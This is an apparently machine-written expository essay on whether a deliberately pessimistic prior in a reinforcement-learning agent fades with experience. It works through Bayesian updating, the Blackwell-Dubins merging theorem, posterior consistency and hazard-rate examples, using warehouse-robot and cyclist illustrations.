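# Does deliberately built-in pessimism in an AI agent's prior survive long stretches of learning?

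## What a pessimistic prior is and what it means for it to survive

A pessimistic prior is a set of starting beliefs that deliberately gives weight to the possibility of catastrophe. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a reasoner begins with probabilities over rival hypotheses and revises them as data come in. Some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed building such a prior into machines that learn by acting, so that the machines treat untried actions as possibly disastrous. But data usually overwhelm a Bayesian's starting beliefs eventually, an effect statisticians call washout, and a machine that runs for years will gather a great deal of data, nearly all of it uneventful. If its caution fades over that time, the machine will be much less safe than its designers thought.

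### The agent and its beliefs

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each history.

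A world-model is a hypothesis about the robot's surroundings: it gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The agent entertains many world-models at once. Its prior is the probability it gives to each of them before it has seen any data, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use Bayes' rule for the update, which for a single step comes to

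$$W_{t+1}(\nu)=\frac{W_t(\nu)\,\nu(e_t\mid H_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\rho}W_t(\rho)\,\rho(e_t\mid H_t,a_t)}.$$

Here $W_t(\nu)$ is the weight of world-model $\nu$ at the start of step $t$ (so $W_1$ is the prior), $H_t$ is the history before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken, $e_t$ is the observation and reward that follow, and the sum runs over all the world-models $\rho$ that the agent considers. At every step the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to $e_t$, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The formula doesn't include the probability of the agent's own action, because the agent's choices determine which data it sees but aren't evidence about the world.

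A pessimistic hypothesis is a world-model in which some event or action leads to catastrophe. The most important catastrophes here are traps, which are situations the agent can never recover from.

### Why a designer would want pessimism

Much of reinforcement learning rules out traps, usually by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that real danger does not exist in such a world, since every mistake is recoverable. But good driving after a car crash does not undo it, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action brings high reward forever, another brings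 low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Avoiding an untried action could mean missing the high reward, and trying it could mean low reward forever, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without some further assumption or outside help. A pessimistic prior makes the agent assume in advance that an untried action leads to Hell, so it may never find Heaven.

Some common measures of success, such as asymptotic optimality, hide the problem. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best achievable *from wherever it then finds itself*. An agent that has fallen into Hell still qualifies, because it could do no better there. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an agent with this guarantee in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Provided the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, any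 given event will, with probability one, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses every recognisable chance of destroying itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean a large loss of ability (hence "incapacitated").

Cohen and Hutter start from the observation that designers can't list the outcomes to avoid in a sufficiently complex environment. If they could, pessimism would be unnecessary. A weak agent in a simple world could get by taking only actions it had seen a trusted human take in the same state. In a complex world, the same state almost never recurs, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. The remaining option is a general suspicion of novelty, which covers failures nobody has thought of.

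### How evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use when it compares two hypotheses at a time. Write $H$ for a pessimistic hypothesis, $R$ for a rival and $D$ for the data:

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid R)}.$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under $H$ than under $R$. Likelihood ratios carry "the full import of the evidence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The ratios for independent observations multiply. A hypothesis with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the data.

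So the odds of $H$ relative to $R$ fall only when the data are less probable under $H$ than under $R$. Safe experience is evidence against a fear only if that experience would have been less likely had the fear been justified. An exposure is an occasion on which the catastrophe would have had some chance of happening if $H$ were true.

Suppose an agent gives $H$ a probability of 20 percent, and the only alternative is that there is no danger. If $H$ puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten per exposure, ten safe exposures multiply the odds of $H$ by $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, and its probability drops to about 8 percent. If $H$ puts the chance at one in a thousand, the same ten exposures leave its probability at 19.8 percent. If $H$ says catastrophe is certain, one safe exposure reduces its probability to zero. Safe days without exposure don't change the probability, so $H$ stays at exactly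 20 percent even after ten thousand of them.

With more than two hypotheses, $H$ can become more probable just because the data refute some of its rivals. Its overall probability falls when the data are less probable under $H$ than under its negation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states as the weak likelihood principle, and the negation is a mixture of all the rivals. Suppose an agent gives 10 percent to the true world-model, 10 percent to a twin that differs only in that one untried action is fatal, and 80 percent to various wrong models in which that action is harmless. Ordinary experience refutes the other models, leaving the true model and its twin at 50 percent each. The agent's probability that the action is fatal has risen fivefold, although the agent has seen no evidence about the action. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on such a pair,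 whose weights keep a fixed ratio as long as the feared event has not happened.

### On-policy and off-policy evidence

The twin survives because the agent never takes the one action on which the two models disagree. Evidence about the results of actions an agent takes is called on-policy, and evidence about the results of other actions is called off-policy.

Suppose a woman cycles to work along a main road and worries that a lorry will hit her. She never takes the canal towpath because she believes it is slippery enough to put a cyclist in the water. Each uneventful commute reduces her fear of lorries but teaches her nothing about the towpath. After twenty years she knows the road very well but still has her original opinion of the towpath, and more commuting by road won't change it.

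Leike proves a general version of the cyclist's success with the road. If a Bayesian agent's prior gives some weight to the true environment, then the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy (the discounted reward it can expect) converges to the correct figure with probability one, whatever the policy is. This follows from merging theorems, which give conditions under which two forecasters who see the same data end up with the same probabilities. The guarantee does not extend to policies the agent doesn't follow. An agent that underrates an alternative may never try it and so never discover the error. If the agent explored enough, its policy would include every action, but the pessimism is there to prevent that exploration.

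The two are harder to separate than the towpath example suggests. If the cyclist thinks that one negligent council maintains both routes, a well-kept road is mild evidence about the towpath too. In the same way, the agent in Plaut and colleagues' theory transfers knowledge between similar situations, though less reliably as the similarity falls. The cyclist can also learn from a colleague who takes the towpath and arrives dry every morning. An AI agent can likewise learn from a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that it can let choose an action on its behalf.

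A safe ride is not evidence against every fear about the road. Suppose the cyclist always wears a reflective vest and suspects that a lorry would hit her without it. Her safe rides in the vest don't test that suspicion. The same difficulty arises in the clinical study of anxiety. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* contains a Bayesian argument that avoidance of a harmless situation should slowly decline. Nobody avoids the situation perfectly, the unprotected occasions turn out to be safe, and the protected ones are at worst uninformative. But the argument holds only if the person consistently allows that the situation may have been harmless all along. Someone who credits her own precautions for every safe outcome can remain just as afraid indefinitely.

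### Where the pessimism can sit

A warehouse robot's designers might make it overestimate a hazard rate, such as the chance per shift that its battery catches fire. Every shift the robot works exposes it to this hazard, so its estimate falls after each safe one. But if the estimate is so high that the robot refuses to work, the exposures stop and the estimate stays high.

Alternatively, the designers might put extra weight on a world-model in which an untried action is a trap. Suppose a robot has never used the ramp to the loading dock. Its usual route is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ramp is worth 1 if it is sound and 0 if it collapses. A robot that maximises expected reward will take the ramp unless it gives collapse a probability above 0.4, so the designers have to set the prior probability higher than that. The robot will then stay off the ramp, and experience on the usual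 route will not lower the probability unless it is also evidence about the ramp.

They could also leave the probabilities alone and change the decision rule. The robot ranks its world-models by posterior weight, keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than some fraction $\beta$ of the total, and then plans for the worst of those it has kept:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

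Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of world-models kept and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $\nu$ is true. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent follows this rule. If collapse has a probability of only 10 percent and $\beta$ is 0.95, the sound-ramp model covers 90 percent, which is less than the 95 percent required, so the collapse model stays in the set and the robot keeps to its usual route. It would do so until the probability of collapse fell below 5 percent. With $\beta$ at 0.85, it would take the ramp at once.

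A rule like this doesn't require a pessimistic prior, but it does require the collapse model's weight to stay above the cut-off, so how the weights change still matters. Planning for the worst can also do more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which maximising the worst-case return had this effect, which is one reason to consider only the worst *plausible* case.

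### What it would mean to survive

Pessimism can survive in the sense that the pessimistic hypothesis keeps its weight, that the agent keeps forecasting catastrophe, or that it keeps acting cautiously. These usually hold or fail together and are easy to confuse, but one can hold while another fails.

A hypothesis can keep its weight without making the agent pessimistic about the future. Suppose the robot gives 50 percent weight to the hypothesis that the ramp was unsound until engineers rebuilt it last spring. If nothing the robot sees from now on bears on the ramp's former state, the hypothesis keeps that weight, but it predicts no future accident and gives the robot no reason to avoid the ramp.

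A forecast of catastrophe can also persist by itself. After enough safe shifts, the robot might abandon the hypothesis that its battery fails one shift in ten for the hypothesis that it fails one shift in a thousand. The original pessimistic hypothesis has lost its weight, but the probability of at least one fire in the next ten thousand shifts is still above 99.9 percent. The robot may keep working anyway because the work is worth the risk.

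Research on people has shown that cautious behaviour can outlast both belief and forecast. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) put volunteers through avoidance training and then fear extinction, tracking fear with danger ratings and skin conductance. Low-cost avoidance persisted through extinction. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* suggests habit as a possible explanation when avoidance outlasts fear. When both remain, the cause may be the towpath problem again, since animals that keep avoiding during extinction training get fewer chances to learn that the threat has passed.

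An ideal Bayesian agent chooses each action from its current posterior, not out of habit. But it can lose its pessimism and still follow a cautious-looking routine for another reason. For example, a robot that no longer expects the ramp to collapse might keep to its usual route because someone has moved the shelves and that route is now quicker. Its behavior would look the same, so its supervisors would find out that it had lost its pessimism only when the shelves were moved back and it drove onto the ramp.

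## Two observers of one machine: when a pessimist comes to agree with an optimist

Merging is easiest to follow when nobody acts. Suppose two people watch a machine that has never failed. Each evening they note whether the day was safe, and once the machine fails they count every later day as failed too. The optimist is sure it will never fail, and the pessimist expects disaster. Both update on the same record by Bayes' rule. Whether their forecasts ever converge depends more on whether the pessimist gave the truth any probability at all than on how strongly she expects disaster.

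### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two people's probabilities for everything that might ever happen to the machine, and let $x_{1:n}$ be the record of the first $n$ days. The total variation distance between their forecasts after $n$ days is

$$d_n=\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A\mid x_{1:n})-Q(A\mid x_{1:n})\bigr|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the machine's future, including those that no finite record can settle, such as "it never fails". So $d_n$ is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. At 0 they agree about everything. At 1 there is some event that one of them thinks certain and the other thinks impossible.

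$Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q\ll P$, if every event $A$ with $P(A)=0$ also has $Q(A)=0$. The theorem, as stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, is that if $Q\ll P$, then $d_n\to 0$ with $Q$-probability one.

Usually $Q$ stands for the true behaviour of the machine and $P$ for an observer's beliefs. The condition then requires only that the observer give some probability to anything that has a real chance of happening. She may still give 99.99 percent of her prior to disasters that the machine could never suffer. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition as being "not too opinionated".

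QuantEcon illustrates the direction with a coin. One person is sure that the probability of heads is below one half and thinks all such values are equally likely. Another thinks all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Their forecasts merge if the true probability is below one half. If it is above, the distance between their forecasts goes to 1, because no number of heads can move the first person's beliefs past one half.

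The proof follows the likelihood ratio $Z_n=Q(x_{1:n})/P(x_{1:n})$. According to $P$, the expected value of tomorrow's ratio is today's ratio, which makes the sequence a martingale, and a martingale that never falls below zero converges with probability one. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit $Z_\infty$ is positive with $Q$-probability one. The distance between the forecasts is

$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\;\big|\;x_{1:n}\bigr]}{2Z_n}.$$

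As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number. Informally, if the observers still disagreed sharply about some future event, learning whether it happened would shift the ratio a good deal, but a ratio that has settled no longer shifts that much.

There is a shorter argument for the machine. Suppose the machine will in fact never fail, and the pessimist gives this a prior probability of $w$. Let $S_n$ be her prior probability that it survives at least $n$ days. After $n$ safe days, she gives "never" a probability of $w/S_n$. The optimist gives it probability one, so $d_n=1-w/S_n$. As $n$ grows, $S_n$ falls towards $w$, because surviving every finite number of days means never failing. So $d_n$ goes to zero if $w$ is positive, however small, but stays at 1 if $w$ is zero.

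A prior that gives positive weight to each of countably many hypotheses meets the condition whenever one of them is true. If $\mu$ is the true hypothesis and $w_\mu$ its weight, the agent's overall probability for any event $A$ is

$$\xi(A)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(A)\;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(A),$$

so $\xi(A)$ can be zero only if $\mu(A)$ is. Computer programs are countable, so a prior can in principle give some weight to every computable account of the world. Leike applies the theorem to the old puzzle of how anyone could learn that all ravens are black from a finite number of ravens. If all ravens are in fact black, and the observer's prior includes the true process, her probability that every raven is black goes to one. "This machine never fails" is a claim of the same kind.

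The condition is also nearly necessary. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that an observer who gives positive probability to every finite record can merge with the truth only if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to her beliefs.

They also show that the theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The step from "survives every finite number of days" to "never fails" needs this rule, but some theories of rational belief, including Leonard Savage's, don't require it. Without it, a pessimist can give 50 percent to the machine never failing and 50 percent to it failing eventually, while giving zero probability to failure by any particular date. Both possibilities give every finite record the same probability, so she stays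 at 50 percent however long the machine runs, even though she has ruled neither out. Standard Bayesian models are countably additive, so pessimism can't persist in them this way.

### A pessimist who gives "never" no weight

A more ordinary prior can also fail the condition. Suppose the pessimist believes that the machine has a fixed daily failure rate $\theta$ and considers all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. Although this range includes zero, a uniform prior assigns probability zero to each single value, including $\theta=0$, the rate at which the machine never fails.

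After $n$ safe days her probability density for the rate is $(n+1)(1-\theta)^n$. Averaging over it gives

$$P(\text{failure tomorrow})=\frac{1}{n+2},\qquad P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ days})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

The chance she gives to the machine failing tomorrow falls steadily as safe days accumulate. But for any fixed number $n$ of safe days, the chance she gives to it surviving the next $m$ days tends to zero as $m$ grows, so she remains certain that it will eventually fail. After 999 safe days, she puts the chance of failure at about 0.1 percent for tomorrow, 50 percent for the next 1,000 days, and 100 percent eventually. However long the safe record, she gives even odds that the machine will fail before that record doubles.

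Now let her move 1 percent of her prior to "never" and keep the other 99 percent as it was. "Never" predicts $n$ safe days with probability one, while the uniform prior predicts them with probability $1/(n+1)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{never}\mid n\text{ safe days})=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+100}.$$

This reaches 50 percent after 98 safe days and about 99 percent after 9,999 safe days, a little over 27 years.

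| Safe days so far | Failure tomorrow (uniform prior) | Failure in next 1,000 days (uniform prior) | Failure eventually (uniform prior) | Failure eventually (1% on "never") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 99% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 100% | 49.7% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 9.0% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 100% | 1.0% |

At the start, the two priors differ by at most one percentage point on any event. After 27 years, eventual failure is still certain under one but has a probability of 1 percent under the other. A designer who chose a smooth prior over failure rates for convenience would have made the agent permanently certain of eventual failure, perhaps without meaning to.

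Two pessimists can also fail to agree with each other. Suppose a second pessimist favours high failure rates, with a prior density of $2\theta$. The two give probability zero to exactly the same events, so the theorem applies in both directions. But if the machine never fails, they keep disagreeing about whether it will double its safe record. After 999 safe days, the uniform pessimist gives it a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 days and the second gives it 25 percent, and the gap stays near 25 points however long the record grows. The theorem guarantees agreement with probability one *according to their own beliefs*. Both are certain that the machine will eventually fail, so the guarantee does not cover a machine that never does.

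Exceptions of this kind are often harmless. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist whose initial estimates of a coin's chance of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. The true chance is 0.65. Because their priors are smooth, both give that exact value zero weight, so the theorem does not cover the case. Their forecasts merge anyway because, with a rate strictly between 0 and 1, the data eventually determine the shape of both posteriors. The distance between them falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips. The machine that never fails is an awkward case because its true rate lies at the edge of the range.

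### Agreement about tomorrow and agreement about forever

Kalai and Lehrer's *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1992; final version 1994) distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Strong merging, which Blackwell and Dubins proved, requires $d_n$ to go to zero over all future events. Weak merging requires agreement only about the next $k$ days, for each fixed $k$. The uniform pessimist puts the chance of failure in the next 30 days at $30/(n+31)$, which goes to zero, so she merges weakly with the optimist, but she never merges strongly with him. Leike notes that her rule for predicting the next day merges weakly with every fixed failure rate, and that no forecaster can merge strongly with all of them.

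Which kind of merging matters depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. Someone who rents the machine by the month can soon ignore the uniform pessimist's fear, but someone deciding whether to build a town beside it can't, because the pessimist still expects a disaster to hit the town. Similarly, an AI agent that discounts future rewards at a constant rate cares mostly about a fixed stretch of time ahead, so weak merging is enough to remove its caution. If the agent instead always plans ahead for about as long as it has already run, it will estimate a 50 percent chance of disaster over that period at every age.

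A still looser notion, almost weak merging, lets the forecasts stay wrong on a fraction of days that shrinks toward zero. Leike describes a forecaster of this sort. In the machine example, she would be a pessimist who is sure that the only dangerous days are the 10th, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on, each with a 50 percent chance of failure. She has a single hypothesis, so evidence can't shift weight to another. She and the optimist make identical forecasts on nearly all days, but on each dangerous day she is as frightened as ever. An inspector who questioned her on a random day would almost certainly conclude that her fear had gone.

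### Priors that never learn

Merging concerns forecasts, while posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis. Joseph Doob proved the classic consistency theorem in 1949. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, states it for independent observations from a distribution with an unknown parameter, assuming that different parameter values produce different distributions of data. Then, for every true value outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of the true value goes to one.

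Liang points out that the theorem's exception for values with prior probability zero matters more than it seems to. Someone who is certain that the parameter is 0 satisfies the theorem but will never learn any other value, since all the other values together have prior probability zero. The uniform pessimist's prior gives $\theta=0$ probability zero, so Doob's theorem doesn't guarantee that she would learn that value, but a direct calculation shows that she would approach it. After $n$ safe days, her probability that the rate exceeds 1 percent is $0.99^{\,n+1}$, which is about one in 23,000 when $n=999$. Her posterior is consistent at zero, yet she remains certain that the machine will fail one day, because she still gives probability zero to a rate of exactly zero.

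Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that guarantees consistency at a particular true value. The prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the truth over a rival. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, call this condition Kullback-Leibler prior support and show that it isn't enough to guarantee consistency when statisticians tune their prior to the same data they then learn from.

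If the machine never fails, a rate of $\theta$ has a divergence of $-\ln(1-\theta)$ from the truth, so the uniform prior meets the condition. The prior of a pessimist who is sure that the rate is at least one in a thousand does not. Her posterior concentrates at one in a thousand, the permitted value closest to the truth. However many safe days she sees, she will put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 days at no less than 63 percent. Ruling out the true rate and those near it is the simplest way to make pessimism about an exposed hazard permanent.

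Stranger failures are possible even when the prior comes as close to the truth as anyone could ask. David Freedman showed in 1963 that this can happen when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but not when the only outcomes are "safe" and "failed". To adapt the idea behind such priors to the machine, suppose it logs the severity of each day's worst fault as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in truth half the days are at level 1, a quarter at level 2, an eighth at level 3, and so on. The observer's prior includes an alarmist model in which severe faults are common, and a long series of nearly correct models, each of which matches the truth up to some ceiling and gives probability zero to anything above it.

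Some of these models are arbitrarily close to the truth, but sooner or later a fault exceeds each model's ceiling and refutes it. A thousand days will typically include a fault of about level 10, which eliminates every model with a lower ceiling. If the prior weights shrink fast enough as the ceilings rise, the surviving models are always too improbable to overtake the alarmist one, which no fault can refute. The posterior then converges on the alarmist model, and the observer becomes certain that severe faults are common despite unlimited evidence that they are rare. Schwartz's condition excludes this prior, because a model that gives probability zero to something that happens has infinite divergence from the truth.

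Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that less contrived priors can go wrong too. Their example, which QuantEcon summarises, concerns estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown. With a Dirichlet process as the prior for the errors (a common choice for unknown distributions), the posterior can fail to converge on the true value even when that value lies within the prior's range. So when the set of hypotheses is rich enough, a prior that includes the truth doesn't ensure that an observer will learn it.

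Diaconis and Freedman also showed, as Petrone and colleagues explain, that a Bayesian's posterior is consistent at every parameter value exactly when every other Bayesian is sure that the two of them will come to agree. Agreement means that their expected values for any bounded, continuous quantity converge. This is looser than strong merging, and it can hold between people whose priors rule out different things.

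### Vovk's criticism of absolute continuity

Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, objects that absolute continuity, which the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires, is too strict a condition. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except two events, A and B. The first gives A a probability of one in a million and B a probability of zero, and the second does the reverse. Neither is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the theorem gives no result, even though they hardly disagree in practice. The theorem also describes only what a Bayesian should believe about future agreement. If her beliefs are badly wrong, her confidence that everyone will converge on them gives little reason to expect that they will.

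Vovk's alternative adds a gambler called Sceptic, who starts with one unit of play money, may never go into debt, and buys tickets on future events at the prices the forecasters quote. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy guaranteeing that either the two forecasts converge in total variation, or Sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, in which case that forecaster counts as discredited. Sceptic bets whenever the forecasts are far enough apart, buying from both forecasters so that the product of the two winnings rises each time. The strategy works even if the forecasters disagree at the start about what is possible and neither is right.

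The uniform pessimist always quotes a price of one half for a ticket that pays 1 if the machine's run of safe days roughly doubles. Each time it does, Sceptic doubles the money, and after 9,999 safe days one unit has become 10,000. If the machine runs forever, the pessimist is discredited, even though her forecasts for the next day keep improving. Against the pessimist who gives a 1 percent chance to the machine never stopping, no strategy can turn one unit into more than 100 while the machine keeps running, because she gave that outcome at least a 1 percent chance from the start. The optimist is safe until the machine stops, and is ruined that day.

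### Actions nobody takes, and how long agreement takes

These theorems all concern a record that both observers see, so for an AI agent they cover only on-policy evidence. As with the cyclist's towpath, the optimist and the pessimist can agree completely about the record and still disagree about what would happen if someone pulled a lever that both are sure nobody will pull, because the lever's effect is not part of the future they are forecasting. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on merging only in this limited sense, among its most probable world-models.

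The theorems also give no bound on how long agreement takes. A pessimist who initially gives "never" a probability of one in a million instead of 1 percent will still come to believe it, but she needs about 2,700 years of safe days to reach 50 percent. The distance $d_n$ need not fall steadily either. QuantEcon constructs a five-outcome example in which the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.200 to 0.233 and the second reduces it to zero.

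In QuantEcon's simulations, the cases where the two observers are slow to agree matter most for safety. The lecture draws 80 coins at random from the sceptic's prior, which favours coins that seldom land heads, and tracks how far apart the two observers are. After 2,000 flips the average distance is still 0.299. The five slowest runs all have a chance of heads below 0.004. If heads stands for failure, these are the safest machines, and the observer who expected heads is the pessimist. She needs so many flips because her prior gave very low failure rates almost no weight.

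Vovk regards the lack of rates as a serious weakness of his own theorem too. For forecasts one day ahead, however, he cites a bound that holds after any number of days. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the two forecasters' probabilities of failure on day $i$. Sceptic can bet so that the winnings $K^{\mathrm{I}}_n$ and $K^{\mathrm{II}}_n$ against them satisfy

$$\ln K^{\mathrm{I}}_n+\ln K^{\mathrm{II}}_n\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2.$$

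If Sceptic has multiplied the money at most a hundredfold against each forecaster, the sum on the right is at most 9.21, so the forecasters can have differed by ten percentage points or more on at most 921 days. Those days could all fall in the first three years or be scattered across centuries.

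## A hazard met every day: how fast fear fades with safe experience

General bounds on disagreement don't determine when the disagreement occurs, because they have to cover every pair of forecasters. For a particular prior, a short calculation gives the timing. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers have made it expect battery fires. The robot is exposed to this hazard on every shift, but no battery ever catches fire. How long it keeps expecting fires depends on the exact prior its designers gave it.

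### An unknown hazard rate

The designers might give the robot a prior over $\theta$, the chance of a fire per shift. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta$(a,b)$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). A safe shift has probability $1-\theta$, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $1-\theta$, which adds one to $b$. After $n$ safe shifts the expected hazard is

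$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid n\text{ safe}]=\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior works like an imaginary record of $a$ fires and $b$ safe shifts, which the real record has to outweigh. Beta(1,9) and Beta(10,90) both start with an estimated fire risk of 10 percent, but the first reaches 1 percent after 90 safe shifts and the second after 900. It always takes $(k-1)(a+b)$ safe shifts to cut the estimate to $1/k$ of its starting value.

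In the long run, $a$ is the only part of the prior that matters. Once $n$ is much larger than $a+b$, the expected hazard is about $a/n$, so a robot that started from Beta(10,90) still expects a hazard about ten times as high as one that started from Beta(1,9), however long they both work. After a long safe record, the probability a robot assigns to going as long again without a fire approaches $2^{-a}$, which is one half when $a=1$ and about one in a thousand when $a=10$.

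### A defect that is either there or not

The designers might instead have a specific defect in mind. If the battery has it, each shift brings a fire with probability $h$, and if not, there is no hazard at all. Each safe shift multiplies the odds of the defect by $1-h$, so

$$O_n=O_0(1-h)^n,\qquad n=\frac{\ln(O_0/O_n)}{-\ln(1-h)}\approx\frac{1}{h}\ln\frac{O_0}{O_n}.$$

Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that a hazard exists or doesn't. If the hazard would strike on 1 percent of shifts, the agent needs about 460 safe shifts before its belief that the hazard exists falls to 1 in 100. If the hazard would strike on one shift in a million, it needs about 4.6 million.

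The odds halve every $0.69/h$ shifts, which is also how long the robot would have to work to have an even chance of a fire if the defect were real. The starting odds matter much less, because the time the belief takes to fade grows only with their logarithm. If $h$ is 1 percent, starting from 1,000 to 1 instead of even odds adds only about 690 shifts.

Software engineers have studied the same quantity, which they call testability. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define it as the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. Usually nobody knows this probability. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that it is hard to show by experiment that a very unlikely event, never yet observed, is impossible, so one can rarely rule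 out faults that almost never cause a failure.

A designer who is unsure of $h$ can spread the weight over many values. Safe shifts then rule out the large hazards first and leave the small ones. A Beta prior spreads its weight over every rate down to zero, so its expected hazard falls only in proportion to $1/n$, while belief in a fixed hazard falls exponentially.

### A catastrophe on an unknown date

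Some fears are about a particular date, such as the day a hidden timer will start a fire. Let $w$ be the prior probability that there is no timer. Safe days up to day $n$ rule out every date up to $n$ but are no evidence against any later date, since the first 4,999 days are certain to be safe if the timer is set for day 5,000. Each later date becomes more probable as the earlier ones are ruled out.

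Still, the fear as a whole must fade if $w$ is positive, just as the pessimist watching the machine came to believe in "never" once she gave it some weight. If $T_n$ is the total prior weight on dates after day $n$, which tends to zero, the probability that a fire will ever come is

$$P(\text{fire eventually}\mid n\text{ safe days})=\frac{T_n}{T_n+w}.$$

A designer can make $T_n$ fall as slowly as desired. The table compares three priors that each put half their weight on "no timer" and spread the other half over dates differently.

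| Share of the dated fires that come after day $n$ | Safe days until "eventually" falls to 1% | Safe days until it falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99^n$ | 458 | 1,375 |
| $1/(n+1)$ | 98 | 999,998 |
| $1/\log_2(n+2)$ | about $6\times10^{29}$ | more than $10^{301{,}000}$ |

The first row is the fixed hazard of 1 percent again, because a constant daily chance of fire produces exactly this distribution of dates. With the logarithmic tail, the robot would remain worried for far longer than the age of the universe, but mostly about a fire in the remote future. After 10,000 safe days, it still assigns a 7 percent chance to a fire eventually, but less than one in a million to a fire tomorrow.

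No choice of dates can avoid this. Let $h_t$ be the probability of a fire on day $t$ that the robot gives the evening before, if every day so far has been safe. The chance of getting through all the days is the product of the terms $1-h_t$, which cannot fall below $w$. Because $-\ln(1-h_t)$ is at least $h_t$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}h_t\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

So the robot's daily fear has a limited total over its whole working life. If the robot gives even odds to "no timer", the limit is 0.69, and it can put tomorrow's risk at 1 percent or more on at most 68 days. If it gives "no timer" only one chance in a million, it can do so on at most 1,374 days, which is less than four years. The designers can choose whether the fear comes early, late or in bursts. With even odds, for instance, putting every dated fire on day 10,000 would keep the robot's probability of a fire at 50 percent for 9,999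 days and then reduce it to zero overnight. The designers can raise the limit only by reducing $w$, the probability of "no timer", and it becomes infinite only at $w=0$.

### The worst prior that the record still allows

These calculations assume that someone has chosen a whole prior, which safety engineers are often unwilling to do. In the early 1990s, British regulators were deciding whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied on software to shut it down in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it had to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review concluded that one in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that part of the reasoning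 seemed to be that people were fairly confident of the stronger figure, so they could safely treat the weaker one as true. They set out to find when such reasoning is justified.

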